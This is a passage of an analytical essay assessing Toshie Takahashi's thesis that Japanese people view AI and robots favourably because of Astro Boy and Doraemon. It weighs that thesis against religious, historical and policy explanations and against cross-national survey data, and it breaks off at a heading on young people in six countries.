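# Toshie Takahashi on Japanese stories about robots and attitudes to AI

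## Astro Boy, Doraemon and the Terminator: what Takahashi claims

Toshie Takahashi is a Japanese media researcher who studies how people imagine and live with artificial intelligence (AI) and robots. She argues that people in Japan tend to view these machines favourably, in part because they grew up with Astro Boy and Doraemon, two robots from children's comics. She says Western audiences think more readily of the Terminator, the killing machine in James Cameron's films.

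Takahashi came to the subject from audience research. Her Waseda University staff profile, *TAKAHASHI, Toshie*, lists a first degree in mathematics, a later doctorate in media and communications from the London School of Economics, and a professorship at Waseda, in Tokyo, since 2012. Her book *Audience Studies* (2009) belongs to a branch of media research that studies what people do with programmes and devices, rather than inferring their opinions from the works they watch. She has worked with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge since 2018, first as a visiting scholar and from 2021 as an associate fellow. *Global AI Narratives (CFI, University of Cambridge)* (2018) lists her as the Japanese partner in the centre's project on how different cultures imagine intelligent machines. She organised the project's Tokyo workshop in September 2018.

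AI narratives, which give the project its name, are the fictional and factual stories through which a society pictures intelligent machines. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which came out of the project's first phase, covers novels, films, news reports and scientists' own accounts of their work. It counts any machine to which people ascribe intelligence, so a comic about a robot cat and a newspaper article about job losses both qualify. Takahashi shares the premise behind the research, that people imagined thinking machines long before anyone could build one, and so the real ones "arrive pre-loaded with meaning", in the words of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Narratives*.

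### The contrast as she states it

Takahashi put her view most plainly in *Media and Communication in the Age of AI*, a December 2025 interview in Waseda University's online magazine, Waseda Weekly. Asked whether Japan and the West differ in their use of AI and social media, she replied that there is "a surprisingly strong negative attitude" towards the introduction of AI in the West, where people treat it as a "foreign entity", like the Terminator. She called Japanese attitudes positive overall, "likely due to the influence of" Doraemon and Astro Boy. She also mentioned Japan's technological development since the war as wider background.

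In that answer, Takahashi describes a difference in attitudes and proposes a cause for it. A survey of attitudes could confirm or refute the difference but could not by itself establish the cause. She uses the word "likely" only for the cause. She gave no figures for either claim in the interview, which she addressed mainly to students.

Takahashi had already drawn this contrast six years earlier. *Human First Innovation* (2019), her slides for a talk on 1 March of that year, set out AI narratives under two headings, "West (Negative)" and "Japan (Positive)". A month later she spoke to the British Society for Literature and Science at Royal Holloway, and her abstract, posted in *Talked on "AI Narratives and Robotics in Japan"* (2019), gives more detail. She wrote that European views tend towards dystopia, with people fearing unemployment and an "AI divide" between those who gain from the technology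 and those it leaves behind. She described Japanese views as tending towards utopia, because people expect AI and robots to help a society with a very large share of old people.

These are different hopes and fears from the ones in the films. Somebody can fear losing a job to software without worrying about killer robots, or want a lifting machine in a nursing home without being fond of characters like Doraemon. Takahashi's causal claim in the Royal Holloway abstract is also narrower than the one in the 2025 interview. In the abstract, Takahashi wrote that manga (comics) and television anime (animation) of the 1950s and 1960s have greatly influenced robotics in Japan. That claim is about the people who build the machines. Showing that the same comics shaped everybody else's opinions would require a different kind of evidence.

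She was wary of the contrast she drew. In the same abstract, she warns about techno-orientalism, the Western habit of picturing Japan or Asia as exotically and inhumanly technological, which has produced many caricatures of the robot-loving Japanese. In the abstract of her main academic article on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence/Robots and Social Impacts* (2019), she traces Japanese AI narratives back to the 1920s and hopes to get "beyond techno orientalism". In a note on a podcast, *Podcast recording @CFI* (2019), she reported the usual explanation based on religion but said she prefers to look to Japanese history, society, politics and economics.

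Ueda and Kimura (2017) draw a similar contrast between Hollywood and anime in *「人工知能」と「人間」が共存する社会*, a Japanese paper on robots in science fiction manga. In *Imagining New Futures*, a study of Tokyo's science museum, Brødsgaard (2024) treats Japan's supposedly unique affinity for robots as a widely circulated narrative that both Japanese and foreign media repeat. If that is right, Takahashi's theory about AI narratives is also an example of one.

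### Three machines and their purposes

Osamu Tezuka first drew Astro Boy, whom Japanese readers know as Atom, as a side character in a 1951 comic, then gave him his own series, which ran from 1952 to 1968. Dr Tenma, the head of the Ministry of Science, loses his son Tobio in a traffic accident and uses all the ministry's resources to build a robot in the boy's likeness. He loves the robot as a son until he notices that it does not grow, then sells it to a circus. A kinder scientist, Dr Ochanomizu, who works for robots' legal rights, takes Astro out of the circus and builds him a pair of robot parents. Astro then attends primary school and uses his 100,000 horsepower to fight villains. Tezuka later recalled that his editor had wanted a robot with human emotions whom readers could feel close to, not one whose head and arms came off.

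*Doraemon*, a comedy that Fujiko F. Fujio began in 1969, is about a blue robot cat without ears who travels back from the twenty-second century to help a schoolboy called Nobita. In *The Terminator* (1984), a cyborg assassin played by Arnold Schwarzenegger travels back from 2029 to kill Sarah Connor, whose son will one day save the world from Skynet, a hostile AI. The anthropologist Beth Singler compares the two in *Between Artificial and Human*, an essay for a London exhibition, and points out that both are time travellers with "somewhat different" missions.

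The plots differ most in the machine's purpose. Tenma builds Astro to replace his dead son, and when this fails, it is Tenma who is cruel. Doraemon's purpose in the story is to look after one boy. The Terminator's purpose is murder, which another machine chose for it.

The machines also have different places among people. Astro has parents, a school and legal rights, and Doraemon has Nobita. The Terminator can go among people only as an infiltrator. Its human looks are camouflage, whereas Astro looks human because his maker was grieving for a child. "Foreign entity" is a fair description of the Terminator. The film is also about a loss of control, since nobody in it can call the machine off. At one of the workshops behind the Royal Society report, researchers presented an analysis of a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles that identified control, or the loss of it, as a recurring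 motif in films about AI.

Japanese roboticists tell the story of Astro much as Takahashi describes. Kasahara (2018), a computer scientist at Waseda, gave the closing remarks at her Tokyo workshop. He told the foreign guests that in Japan robots with AI "are friends" who live with human beings and help them. He said that Astro always helps people and, in one version of the story, dies for them.

Astro Boy was also shown in America, however, which complicates the comparison with Japan. *Robot Ghosts*, a scholarly book on Japanese science fiction, calls Astro Boy the first of many friendly Japanese robots, in contrast to the "phobic images" of Western science fiction, but it also records that the series appeared on American television in 1963, the year of its Japanese debut. Plenty of Americans now around seventy could have grown up with it. If a childhood with Astro were enough to make people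 warm to robots, these Americans should show some sign of it. Doraemon is a clearer case because, as Singler notes, the English-language version did not reach America until 2014.

### The Baymax posters

Takahashi illustrates the contrast with a film shown in both countries, Disney's *Big Hero 6* (2014). Its main characters are Hiro, a boy inventor in a city called San Fransokyo, and Baymax, a large inflatable robot that Hiro's brother built to look after people. After the brother dies, Baymax comforts Hiro, who fits the robot with armour and leads a team of friends against a masked villain. In her 2019 slides, Takahashi captioned the Japanese and American posters "Love & friendship (Japan)" and "Action & battle (US)".

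The trailers followed the same pattern. Disney released the film in Japan as *Baymax*, and Armstrong, in *Japanese Trailer for Big Hero 6 Tells a Different Story*, noted that none of the new footage in the Japanese trailer showed the superhero team. SoraNews24's *Big Hero 6 ads in Japan leave out the action* (2014) compared the Japanese and American trailers. The Japanese one opens with Hiro talking about his dead brother, displays the question of whether kindness can save the world, and closes with Baymax's promise to protect Hiro whatever happens. In the American one, a police officer reads back Hiro's report of an attack by a man in a kabuki mask, and Baymax's last line is a joke about having jumped out of a window.

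Disney evidently judged that tenderness would sell tickets in Japan and that fighting would sell them in America. Distributors have money at stake in guessing what an audience wants, so this is useful evidence about taste in films, but not necessarily about attitudes to robots. The writer for SoraNews24 describes soft advertising as standard practice in Japan, especially for Disney, so a Disney film without a robot might well have been advertised the same way. The writer also recalls that Nintendo draws Kirby, a video game character who is not a robot, with a fiercer expression for the American market. A test of Takahashi's reading would need posters for comparable films without robots, to see whether the difference between the two countries shrinks or disappears.

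The Japanese audience did not respond quite as the campaign assumed, either. SoraNews24 quotes viewers who were delighted by the action, including one who recommended the film to anyone who likes robot anime and another who wished that Japanese cinemas would show the American advertisements. The division was also less sharp on the American side than two captions can convey. A second American trailer began with narration very like the Japanese narration, and /Film's *Big Hero 6 posters* described a pair of posters that showed Baymax as both cute and powerful.

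A more basic problem with using the posters as evidence of Western fear is that the American Baymax fights on Hiro's side. An American studio made a film about a caring robot and sold him to American families as a hero, which is hard to reconcile with the label "West (Negative)".

### Stories that do not fit

Other Western machines are hard to fit into that category too. The Royal Society report begins its history with Homer's *Iliad*, in which golden attendants faithfully serve the smith-god Hephaestus. It also includes C-3PO, the translator and diplomat of *Star Wars*, and the Minds, the benevolent AIs that govern society in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels. According to the report, popular portrayals in the English-speaking West run to both extremes, exaggerated optimism and melodramatic pessimism. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Schwarzenegger's machine returns, reprogrammed to protect Sarah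 Connor's son. That film took more than $500 million at the box office, against $78 million for the first, so a Western viewer who thinks of the Terminator may be thinking of a protector.

Some Western critics even worry that Western fiction is too kind to machines. In TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us "good" AI*, Singler argues that a fictional AI has to talk to be useful in a story, and that this encourages people to mistake fluent communication for intelligence. The article describes the danger of people trusting chatbots too much.

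Japanese fiction also has plenty of conflict between humans and machines. Inspector Tawashi, a detective in *Astro Boy*, suspects a robot whenever there is a crime, and several times he suspects Astro. Kasahara's affectionate summary includes evil robots. The Story Museum, a British museum of children's stories, notes that robots in the series face discrimination and that, in a long storyline, Astro leads a revolution for equality with humans. A 1980 remake was darker, and *Pluto*, a 2003 manga that retells one of Tezuka's stories, is a murder mystery in which someone is destroying the world's most advanced robots. In the animated film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), a computer program breaks into human minds and then demands political asylum.

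These examples show that people and machines do not always live in harmony in Japanese fiction. They weaken Takahashi's claim less than they may seem to, because the reader's sympathy is with the robot. Tezuka's rebel is the hero and wants to be treated as an equal, whereas the robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", revolt and destroy their masters.

So both cultures have stories about both friendly and frightening machines, and Takahashi's argument depends on which kind comes to mind first. Fiction is only partly responsible for that. Singler complains that the press uses pictures of the Terminator to illustrate even the most mundane advances in AI. Editors who choose the Terminator over C-3PO help create the association that Takahashi attributes to the films.

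### A researcher who wants to build Doraemon

The careers of some living researchers support her narrower claim, that the comics influenced robotics. Masahiko Osawa, an associate professor at Nihon University in Tokyo, has made building Doraemon his life's aim and plans to finish in 2044. He explained the plan in a 2026 interview, Keio University's *Building a Truly Caring Doraemon Through Japan's World-Leading HAI Technology*. "HAI" stands for human-agent interaction, the study of systems in which people and robots or AI work together. Osawa compares such a system to the partnership between Nobita and Doraemon.

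Doraemon has influenced Osawa's choice of problem. He wants to build a machine that people perceive as having a heart and accept as a companion, and he reasons that the engineering becomes easier if people help the robot. For years he avoided language-based methods because he thought they might obscure the essence of intelligence, and he adopted them only after large language models changed his mind. He does not expect to produce one definitive Doraemon, since everyone has a different idea of what Doraemon should be.

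Like Osawa, the AI researcher Hitoshi Matsubara describes an early attachment to a fictional robot. In TJF's *Making Artificial Intelligence with Feeling* (2017), he recalls being entranced by the *Astro Boy* cartoon in kindergarten. Such testimony supports the claim about robotics, but it is clearly biased because it leaves out people who loved the same programmes as children and went into other fields.

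Osawa is unsure how Doraemon influenced him. In a 2023 Japanese interview, Ad Studies' *心を感じるロボットをみんなでつくる*, he said that he probably became interested in technology because he wanted to build Doraemon, and that according to his mother he first said the name at the age of two. In 2026 he told Keio that he does not know why it was Doraemon, and that any explanation he gives feels untrue. He also recalled that when he was small, the adults around him laughed at the idea of building Doraemon, and he learned to keep it to himself. His memory contrasts with Takahashi's description of Japan as a country brought up on friendly robots.

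## Shinto or history: why the stories might differ

Japanese stories may have had friendlier robots than Western ones, and the usual explanation is religious. Shinto, Japan's indigenous religious tradition, venerates spirits called kami in nature, places and sometimes objects. It is a form of animism, the view that objects, plants and places can have a spirit, as well as people and animals.

### The argument from religion

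The argument starts from the Christian belief that God made human beings in his own image. Christians have also traditionally kept the creator, human beings and things separate. Anybody who builds an artificial person crosses both boundaries, by doing God's work and giving a thing the standing of a human. A writer brought up on these ideas will tend to treat the invention as a transgression and the machine's revolt as the punishment. Japanese tradition, on this account, has no such boundaries. If a rock or an old doll can have a spirit, a robot can have one without offending anybody, and storytellers can imagine it as a companion.

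Atsuo Takanishi, a roboticist at Takahashi's university, holds a version of this view. In the profile *Prof. Atsuo Takanishi*, he describes the Christian objection as a rule that humans, whom God made, must not make humanoids. He says Japanese people see life or a god even in a rock and regard robots as if they were alive, whereas Westerners consider them evil or, at best, tools. Some of his support is weak. He cites a theory that Japanese people hear birdsong and wind with the left half of the brain and Westerners with the right, but if the brain accounts for the difference in attitudes, religion explains little of it. He also recommends Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* as a lesson for Westerners because its robot boy has a purer mind than the humans. But the film is American, and in it a family takes in the robot in place of their sick child and then abandons him, much as Tenma abandons Astro.

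The ethnologist Tadao Umesao had made a better case in 1973, in a speech to a world congress of industrial designers in Kyoto. The philosopher Makoto Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), traces the theory back to this speech. Umesao told the designers that animism was still alive in Japan, although development was destroying the woods and fields where the spirits had lived. He said the gods had begun to move into buildings, machines and tools. As evidence, he cited the New Year decorations people hung on their cars and bicycles and the rice cakes they set out for the telephone and the television. In 1983 the anthropologist Takuji Okuno gave the name techno-animism to the thesis that an animist heritage makes Japanese people treat machines as having spirit or life. Anne Allison's book *Millennial Monsters* (2006) spread the term among English speakers.

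Customs are better evidence for this thesis than doctrine, because people can keep them without holding any theory about spirits. The historian Tomoji Odori describes several in *ロボット・宗教・ジェンダー* ("Robots, Religion, Gender", 2022). At Kanda Myojin, a Shinto shrine in Tokyo, a priest waves a ritual wand over old computers before their disposal, and Buddhist priests have held funerals for Sony's robot dog, AIBO, since 2015. A Zen master told the roboticist Masahiro Mori that robots are enlightened by nature. A defender of the religious explanation therefore needs to show only that Japanese people find it natural to thank a laptop, even if they don't believe it has a soul. That habit is enough because an artist who draws a robot as somebody's friend can rely on readers having it.

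Odori accepts the argument for Japan's older religion and culture, but he found cases that don't fit the old contrast between Eastern and Western religion. In 2017 a robot was offered to chant at Japanese Buddhist funerals for a quarter of a human priest's fee. By 2019 it had officiated at only one, and critics said that empty chanting by a machine without a heart insulted the dead. Also in 2017, German Protestants celebrated 500 years of the Reformation in Wittenberg with BlessU-2, a robot pastor that blessed visitors in their own languages while light shone from its hands. Some visitors frowned, but most queued up cheerfully. Christopher Benek, a Presbyterian minister in Florida, has suggested that a robot capable of love might seek salvation, and has raised the possibility of baptising one. Odori calls the contrast a useful working hypothesis that often fails to match reality.

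Shinto also does not easily explain why so many Japanese robots look human. Brødsgaard cites the historian Yulia Frumer, who objects that if kami can live in any object, engineers do not need to make a machine look human to make it familiar. Shinto might therefore explain affection towards cars and computers, but not why Astro has a human face. Brødsgaard also cites Fabio Gygi, who argues that spiritual intellectuals created the animism-centred Shinto in these explanations when they reconceived the religion in the late twentieth century. If Gygi is right, this version of Shinto may be more recent than *Astro Boy*, although the explanations treat it as ancient.

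### Why Takahashi looks elsewhere

Takahashi presents the religious explanation as a consensus rather than as her own view. In her April 2019 post about the Cambridge podcast, she asks why Japanese AI narratives differ from Western ones and answers that "the consensus so far seems to point to" Christianity in the West and techno-animism in Japan. She then notes that critics see techno-animism as reinforcing stereotypes of Japan that have led to a long tradition of techno-orientalism in the West. She therefore turns to history, society, politics and economics.

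The word "techno-orientalism" adapts the title of Edward Said's *Orientalism* (1978), a study of how European writers and scholars imagined the East as Europe's opposite. Scholars usually credit the word to David Morley and Kevin Robins, two British media researchers who wrote about Western panic over Japan in the early 1990s. Brødsgaard dates the rise of techno-orientalism itself to the 1980s and says it has arguably turned into "wacky orientalism", in which Japan is a crazy country full of robots. Takahashi had addressed the subject before the podcast, in a December 2018 talk in Cardiff subtitled "Beyond Techno-Orientalism". In *Science in Public2018 学会発表*, Takahashi (2018) hoped the talk would help people understand Japan a little better.

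Techno-animism could encourage the caricature. It attributes a Japanese person's liking for robots to an ancient instinct about spirits that no change in wages, politics or technology would alter, whereas a European who distrusts robots is assumed to have a reason, such as the fear of losing a job.

Still, Takahashi's "therefore" is not a strong inference. An explanation can please people who hold a stereotype and also be true, and she gives no evidence in the post that this one is false. Frumer's research offers a better reason to prefer a historical explanation, because it found many instances of Japanese people who were terrified of machines before the war. Shinto is older than both the terror and the later fondness, so it cannot by itself explain the change. This objection applies less to Umesao's version, in which the gods moved into machines only when the countryside disappeared. But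 that version attributes much of the change to a historical cause, the growth of cities.

### A history since the 1920s

In the abstract of her 2019 article, which she reposted in English, Takahashi says she will set out AI narratives "within Japanese historical and social contexts since the 1920s" (Takahashi 2019, *Publication*). The abstract names no events, but any such history should include the arrival of Čapek's *R.U.R.* in Japan and the construction of a machine called Gakutensoku.

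Čapek's play *R.U.R.* appeared in Japanese in 1924, four years after its publication in Czech, and caused a stir. Its robots are workers made of artificial flesh and blood, and their human owners lose the will to work before the robots revolt. Sun Minqiao describes how the robot's image changed in 1920s Japan in *日本のモダニズム時代における「ロボット」イメージの変容*. Newspapers and magazines applied the word "robot" to one mechanical invention after another, until readers pictured metal instead of flesh. Čapek disliked the change, but some artists and intellectuals in Japan were looking for a new kind of beauty in machines, and they gave the metal robot meanings that were not in the play.

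The biologist Makoto Nishimura built Gakutensoku, which is often described as Japan's first robot. Odori dates it to 1926 and Brødsgaard to 1928. Its name means roughly "learning from universal rules". Odori calls it a robot that does no work, because Nishimura built it for thought and art. Its face resembled that of a Buddha or a high priest. It appeared to meditate until a lamp in its left hand signalled inspiration, and then it wrote with its right. Gakutensoku looks almost like a reply to Čapek's robots, whose only purpose is labour. Because Nishimura chose religious imagery, a historical account cannot leave religion out altogether.

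Takahashi is more specific about the period after the war. In her Royal Holloway talk, she planned to present the manga and television anime of the 1950s and 1960s "within historical and social contexts", and in the 2025 interview she mentioned Japan's postwar technological development. Brødsgaard supplies a link between the two, writing that Japanese institutions tied technology to national identity as they rebuilt the country. The first readers of *Astro Boy* were children in a defeated country that expected machines to make it prosperous, and a brave, kind robot suited that hope. Takahashi lists these elements in her abstracts but does not say how one led to another, so this explanation is a reconstruction from several brief statements.

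Some supposedly ancient traditions also date from those decades. Writers on Japanese robots often begin with the karakuri, wooden mechanical dolls of the Edo period (1600–1867), as proof that the country has always loved automata. Craftsmen built them with imported Dutch clockwork. Selma Šabanović, whom Brødsgaard cites, argues that people in Japan rediscovered the dolls in the 1960s, the decade when Astro reached television, and have since used them to make robots seem naturally Japanese.

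Kureha mentions an economic cause that would suit Takahashi's approach well, although Takahashi does not cite it in these texts. Japanese factories installed industrial robots in the 1980s without provoking much fear of unemployment. Admirers of techno-animism point out that workers gave the machines names. The roboticist Makoto Nakayama offers the simpler explanation that large employers kept their staff for life, so robots did not put anyone out of work. Fear of unemployment is the first item in Takahashi's description of European dystopias. If Nakayama is right, that part of the contrast with Japan depended on lifetime employment, and Kureha warns that robots may meet more resistance now that this system has broken down.

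Takahashi's remaining cause, the ageing of Japanese society, helps to explain present-day enthusiasm for machines in nursing homes, but it cannot explain a comic that began in 1952, when the population was young. Brødsgaard reports that 29 per cent of people in Japan were over 65 in 2022, and cites a forecast that the country would need 770,000 foreign workers a year to keep its labour force steady. Japan restricts immigration, so officials have a strong motive to hope for robots.

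### The complexity model

Takahashi connects these different causes through what she calls the complexity model of communication, in which large social forces and individuals' uses of media and machines shape each other. Takahashi (2016), in *Talked on complexity model of communication with computer images*, describes numerous interacting systems between the micro level and the macro level. In her 2019 slides, she lists national power, global power and the communication revolution as the large forces, and places agency, empowerment and engagement with AI and robots at the level of individuals. Her diagram also includes homes, schools, companies, communities and cities.

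The model draws on chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny differences can grow into large ones. Her slides use the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's image of a butterfly in Peking whose wings could cause a storm in New York a month later. They also place Japan in 2019 at "the edge of chaos", a term from complexity theory for the state between order and disorder in which a system can reorganise itself.

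If the model applies to robots, influence runs in several directions. Postwar policy affected what Tezuka's readers hoped for from technology. A few of those readers became engineers, and their machines changed what the next generation expected from a comic. Audiences also interpret stories for themselves. One child may finish *Astro Boy* wanting to build robots, another may come away hating circuses, and a third may forget it. The audience research in which Takahashi trained found such differences, so nobody can infer a country's attitudes from its comics.

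It also makes her own summary look too simple. In the 2025 interview she attributed positive attitudes to the likely influence of Doraemon and Astro Boy, but in a chaotic system there is no hope of identifying the one small event that caused a large effect. Her remark makes most sense as shorthand for a longer chain of causes, although she did not present it that way to her students.

The model's weakness is that it rules out very little. It is equally compatible with warm attitudes, cold attitudes or no national pattern. Researchers can use it to decide what to study, such as what people do with a robot at home, but not to predict what they will find.

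### Kureha's case against techno-animism

Kureha, who teaches at Yamaguchi University and once worked with a robotics laboratory in Osaka, supplies the evidence missing from Takahashi's post. He divides techno-animism into an observation, an explanation and a value judgement. The observation is that Japanese people, unlike Westerners, see spirit in artificial objects and are friendly towards them. The explanation is that this attitude comes from a traditional, largely religious view of nature. The value judgement is that this attitude makes Japan better suited to a future with robots.

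He first distinguishes treating an object as alive from treating it as a friend, which Okuno had not done. Somebody who hits a faulty television in anger does the first but hardly the second. In old Japanese folktales, *tsukumogami*, tools that acquire a spirit after long use, sometimes curse their owners. Children in one experiment thought of a robot as humanlike and abused it anyway. So even if animism is widespread in Japan, it does not imply friendliness.

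Kureha finds some support for the claim about animism, since Japanese survey respondents are more likely than Europeans and Americans to say that objects can have souls. He finds no adequate support for the claim that Japanese people are especially friendly towards robots. He accepts that Christianity may be one reason some Europeans dislike humanlike robots, which is a small part of the religious argument but perhaps the most defensible.

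Kureha uses the history of nature in Japan to argue against the explanation from tradition. Okuno wrote that East Asians used to talk with the animals and plants around them and now relate to machines in the same way. Historians have largely discredited this view. Whalers' memorial rites for whales are often cited as an example of harmony with animals, but according to the scholar of religion Ikuo Nakamura, they grew out of dread. People cut down so much of Japan's forest that much of the countryside was bare until modern times. Conrad Totman, who wrote the standard history of the subject, attributes the survival of the remaining woods to rules on felling and replanting that the shogunate and the villages made for practical reasons. If there was no traditional friendship with nature, modern Japanese people cannot have extended it to robots.

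Kureha also argues that the benefits of techno-animism are vague and that praising it can do harm, for example by distracting from real problems. In 2011 the city of Nanto gave PARO, a robot seal, an entry in a family register with its Japanese developer as the father. Foreigners who have lived in Japan for decades cannot have their own register unless they naturalise. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, whom Kureha cites here, also reports that roboticists cut short her questions about women's work by calling them a Western way of thinking.

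The other danger is that people who treat machines as living things become easier to exploit, for instance by a manufacturer who says a robot has needs and charges its owner for meeting them. Most people who behave as if a robot had a mind deny that it has one when asked, and Kureha considers the habit harmless in most cases. In slides for a 2022 symposium, he gives a more tactical reason for roboticists to drop the theory. Japanese parents have already embraced poorly supported scares about video games and the brain, and a similar scare about robots may follow. If it does, roboticists who have been promoting a theory without evidence will be in a poor position to demand evidence for the scare.

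His argument is about animism. He mentions manga and anime such as *Astro Boy* only as another cause that writers often give, and adds in a footnote that the Japan scholar Cosima Wagner rejected this explanation along with animism and the karakuri dolls. Part of his argument still applies to Takahashi. If Japanese people are no friendlier to robots than anyone else, there is no special friendliness for comics to explain. His warning about distraction also applies to her, because "Japan (Positive)" can hide a problem just as effectively as a theory about spirits can.

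The historical objection does not affect Takahashi's claim, because how medieval villagers felt about their forests has no bearing on what children read in 1952. Kureha even leaves room for her claim, since he accepts that Japanese people are more inclined to attribute souls to objects and says the origin of this tendency is unknown. Years of reading about a robot cat with feelings could have contributed to it. That is only a guess, but a survey could test it by comparing Japanese people who grew up with these comics with those who did not.

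### A robot nation by policy

Kureha suspects that Japanese society invented its image as a robot-friendly culture rather than inheriting it. He cites research by Wagner and by Mateja Kovacic, who found that government, industry and universities advertised Japanese robot culture as special to increase demand for robots. The anthropologist Akinori Kubo found that postwar roboticists used animist imagery for their own work. On this view, the state and the engineers are a separate cause, alongside religion and comics.

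Brødsgaard studied how such promotion works at the Miraikan, the national science museum in Tokyo, which opened in 2001 under a government plan to revive research after the recession of the 1990s. She followed its online presence in 2020 and 2021 and again in late 2023, when she also visited once before and once after its main robot exhibition reopened. Children there can pet PARO and AIBO or hold up a sign that asks Keparan, a furry blue robot, to wink. They then carry a tablet through a model town of the future and are invited to imagine having a robot friend, a robot that takes over their work or a body with robotic parts. Earlier visitors saw lifelike androids and were asked what it means to be human. In Brødsgaard's reading, the new exhibition presents robots as an inevitable part of everyday life.

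She calls this a sociotechnical imaginary, a term from the study of science and society for a shared vision of a desirable future that institutions maintain and perform in public. In the Japanese version, robots will ease the labour shortage and help women combine jobs with children, so the country can remain much as it is. The belief that Japanese people naturally love robots makes this future look like a continuation of the past. Brødsgaard finds the same thinking in government strategies from 2007 onwards, including Society 5.0, a 2016 plan to solve social problems with AI and robotics. Takahashi's 2019 slides open with Society 5.0 as Japan's "paradigm shift" and end with a sustainable version of it in 2040. She promises a political explanation of Japanese narratives, but in that talk she started from the government's narrative.

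State promotion cannot have created the idea of the friendly robot, since Astro was already half a century old when the museum opened. It better explains why the idea has lasted, and it fits the complexity model, in which national power is one of the large forces. Brødsgaard examined what the museum presents, not how the public receives it, so her study does not establish how well the promotion works. She does mention earlier visitors who saw robots mainly as convenient tools.

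## What surveys and fieldwork show about Japanese attitudes

A museum can promote friendly robots for twenty years without changing public attitudes, so researchers have to ask people in Japan and the West what they think to find out whether the Japanese are more positive about robots and AI. The answer depends on what "positive" means. It could mean that people like robots, expect AI to bring benefits, are not afraid of it, or use it. These often don't go together. Someone can be fond of AIBO and never open a chatbot, and a student who uses a chatbot every night can still worry about its effect on her ability to think. Takahashi's heading "Japan (Positive)" could cover all four meanings, and the surveys give a different result for each.

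### Takahashi's own studies

Takahashi has interviewed and surveyed young people about AI and robots since 2016, when she questioned 200 Japanese high school students. She describes the project in *Youth and AI* (2018). One part of the questionnaire, which she designed with the android builder Hiroshi Ishiguro, covered new technologies such as holograms, virtual reality and robots. She concluded that young Japanese people seem to adapt to them easily, although only 20 per cent supported implanting brain chips or replacing legs with artificial ones to improve a person's abilities. Another part covered the opportunities and risks of AI. In a third, she asked young people in Japan, Italy and Australia whether they agreed with the use of robots in eleven sectors.

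The Japanese respondents accepted robots in most sectors, but 45 per cent preferred human service in healthcare, 40 per cent in the care of children, the elderly and disabled people, and 25 per cent in education. About 90 per cent thought humans should discuss the decisions that AI and robots make. About 70 per cent wanted to use AI effectively and to consider its regulation with people around the world, and about half wanted to create a world in which they coexist with robots.

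These answers are hopeful, but half is a modest share for a country said to have grown up with Doraemon. Many respondents also wanted a human in care work, the area where Takahashi says Japanese people place their hopes for robots. She chose to focus on opportunities in this account, so it gives no percentages for the risks. It also does not state how many people answered each question. The part on opportunities and risks drew on a symposium held in March 2017, so some of the answers probably date from after 2016.

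Takahashi's 2019 slides mention a survey of 354 people aged 15 to 29, under the headings "Young people and AI images" and "Tendencies toward AI/Robots". The text of the slides doesn't include results. The first topic is more promising for her argument, because a survey of images could show whether young people think of Doraemon when they hear the word "AI".

The slides also describe fieldwork with PARO, the robot seal, in a nursing home. Takahashi did it with PARO's inventor, Takanori Shibata, and labelled two of the pictures "Before" and "After", but again the text reports no outcome. In *Youth and AI* she predicts that robots like PARO will soothe old people without medicine and so reduce the cost of healthcare and labour. Fieldwork of this kind suits her complexity model, but residents of a German nursing home might stroke the seal just as readily. Only a similar study there could show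 whether being Japanese makes a difference.

The same limit applies to any survey of Japanese people alone. It can show how common an opinion is in the sample, how teenagers differ from pensioners and, if repeated, whether opinions are changing, but not whether Japan differs from the West. Nobody can tell whether 50 per cent is high or low without knowing how Italians, for example, would answer. The part of Takahashi's project that included Italy and Australia has the right design for this comparison, but she gives only the Japanese figures.

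### Liking robots

Researchers have been comparing countries' attitudes to robots since well before ChatGPT. Kureha, who relies partly on this research to argue against techno-animism, summarises six such studies. In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published an online comparison of China, Germany, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. The Japanese were less positive than people had supposed, and the Americans were the most positive. A year later Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues compared university students in three countries. The South Koreans and Americans had both good and bad images of robots, while the Japanese had no strong images of either kind.

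Karl MacDorman and colleagues (2009) compared Japanese and American university staff's attitudes to robots. The Japanese were more favourable on a questionnaire, but the researchers found no difference between the countries on an implicit association test, which infers an attitude from how quickly somebody pairs ideas, such as robots and pleasant words. They suggested that participants may have wanted to appear fonder of robots than they were. Kureha adds that, if so, there may be more social pressure in Japan to sound positive. He also warns that professors do not represent a nation and that psychologists have questioned the validity of the implicit association test.

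Later studies do not support the belief that the Japanese are especially fond of robots in general, and their results on humanlike robots are mixed. Kerstin Haring and colleagues (2014) found Japanese and European students equally positive about robots in general, but the Japanese had a stronger preference for humanlike ones. Nomura and colleagues found the same preference when they compared Japan with Britain in 2015. This preference fits Takahashi's explanation better than the religious one, since Astro has a human face. But in 2017 Hiroko Kamide and Tatsuo Arai found that Americans were more comfortable with humanlike robots than the Japanese were.

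### Less nervous, but not more excited

The figures for AI are much newer. Ipsos, a market research company, asks people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI excite them and whether they make them nervous. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that almost equal numbers say yes to each question, and that many people feel both. In Japan, 47 per cent were excited and 31 per cent nervous, according to PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026). In Britain, 29 per cent were excited and 62 per cent nervous, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*.

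The sharp contrast between Japan and Britain fits Takahashi's argument. Compared with the world average, however, Japanese people are unusually calm about AI but not unusually excited about it. Japan is 19 points below the average of 50 per cent for nervousness. Its 47 per cent for excitement must be close to average, since excitement and nervousness are almost level worldwide. This pattern is better explained by the Terminator not coming readily to mind in Japan than by people looking forward to a robot like Doraemon.

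Takahashi's description of the West also holds up fairly well. In *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, Diego-Rosell (2026) reports from a Gallup survey of 37 countries that optimism outweighs concern overall but worry is high in Western countries. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes lower expectations and more scepticism in North America and Europe, and the most consistent optimism in Southeast Asia. Japan's calm is unlikely to come from ignorance of AI, since a 2025 Pew Research Center survey found that about half of Japanese adults had heard a lot about it, much the same share as in Germany, France and the United States.

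### Young people in six countries

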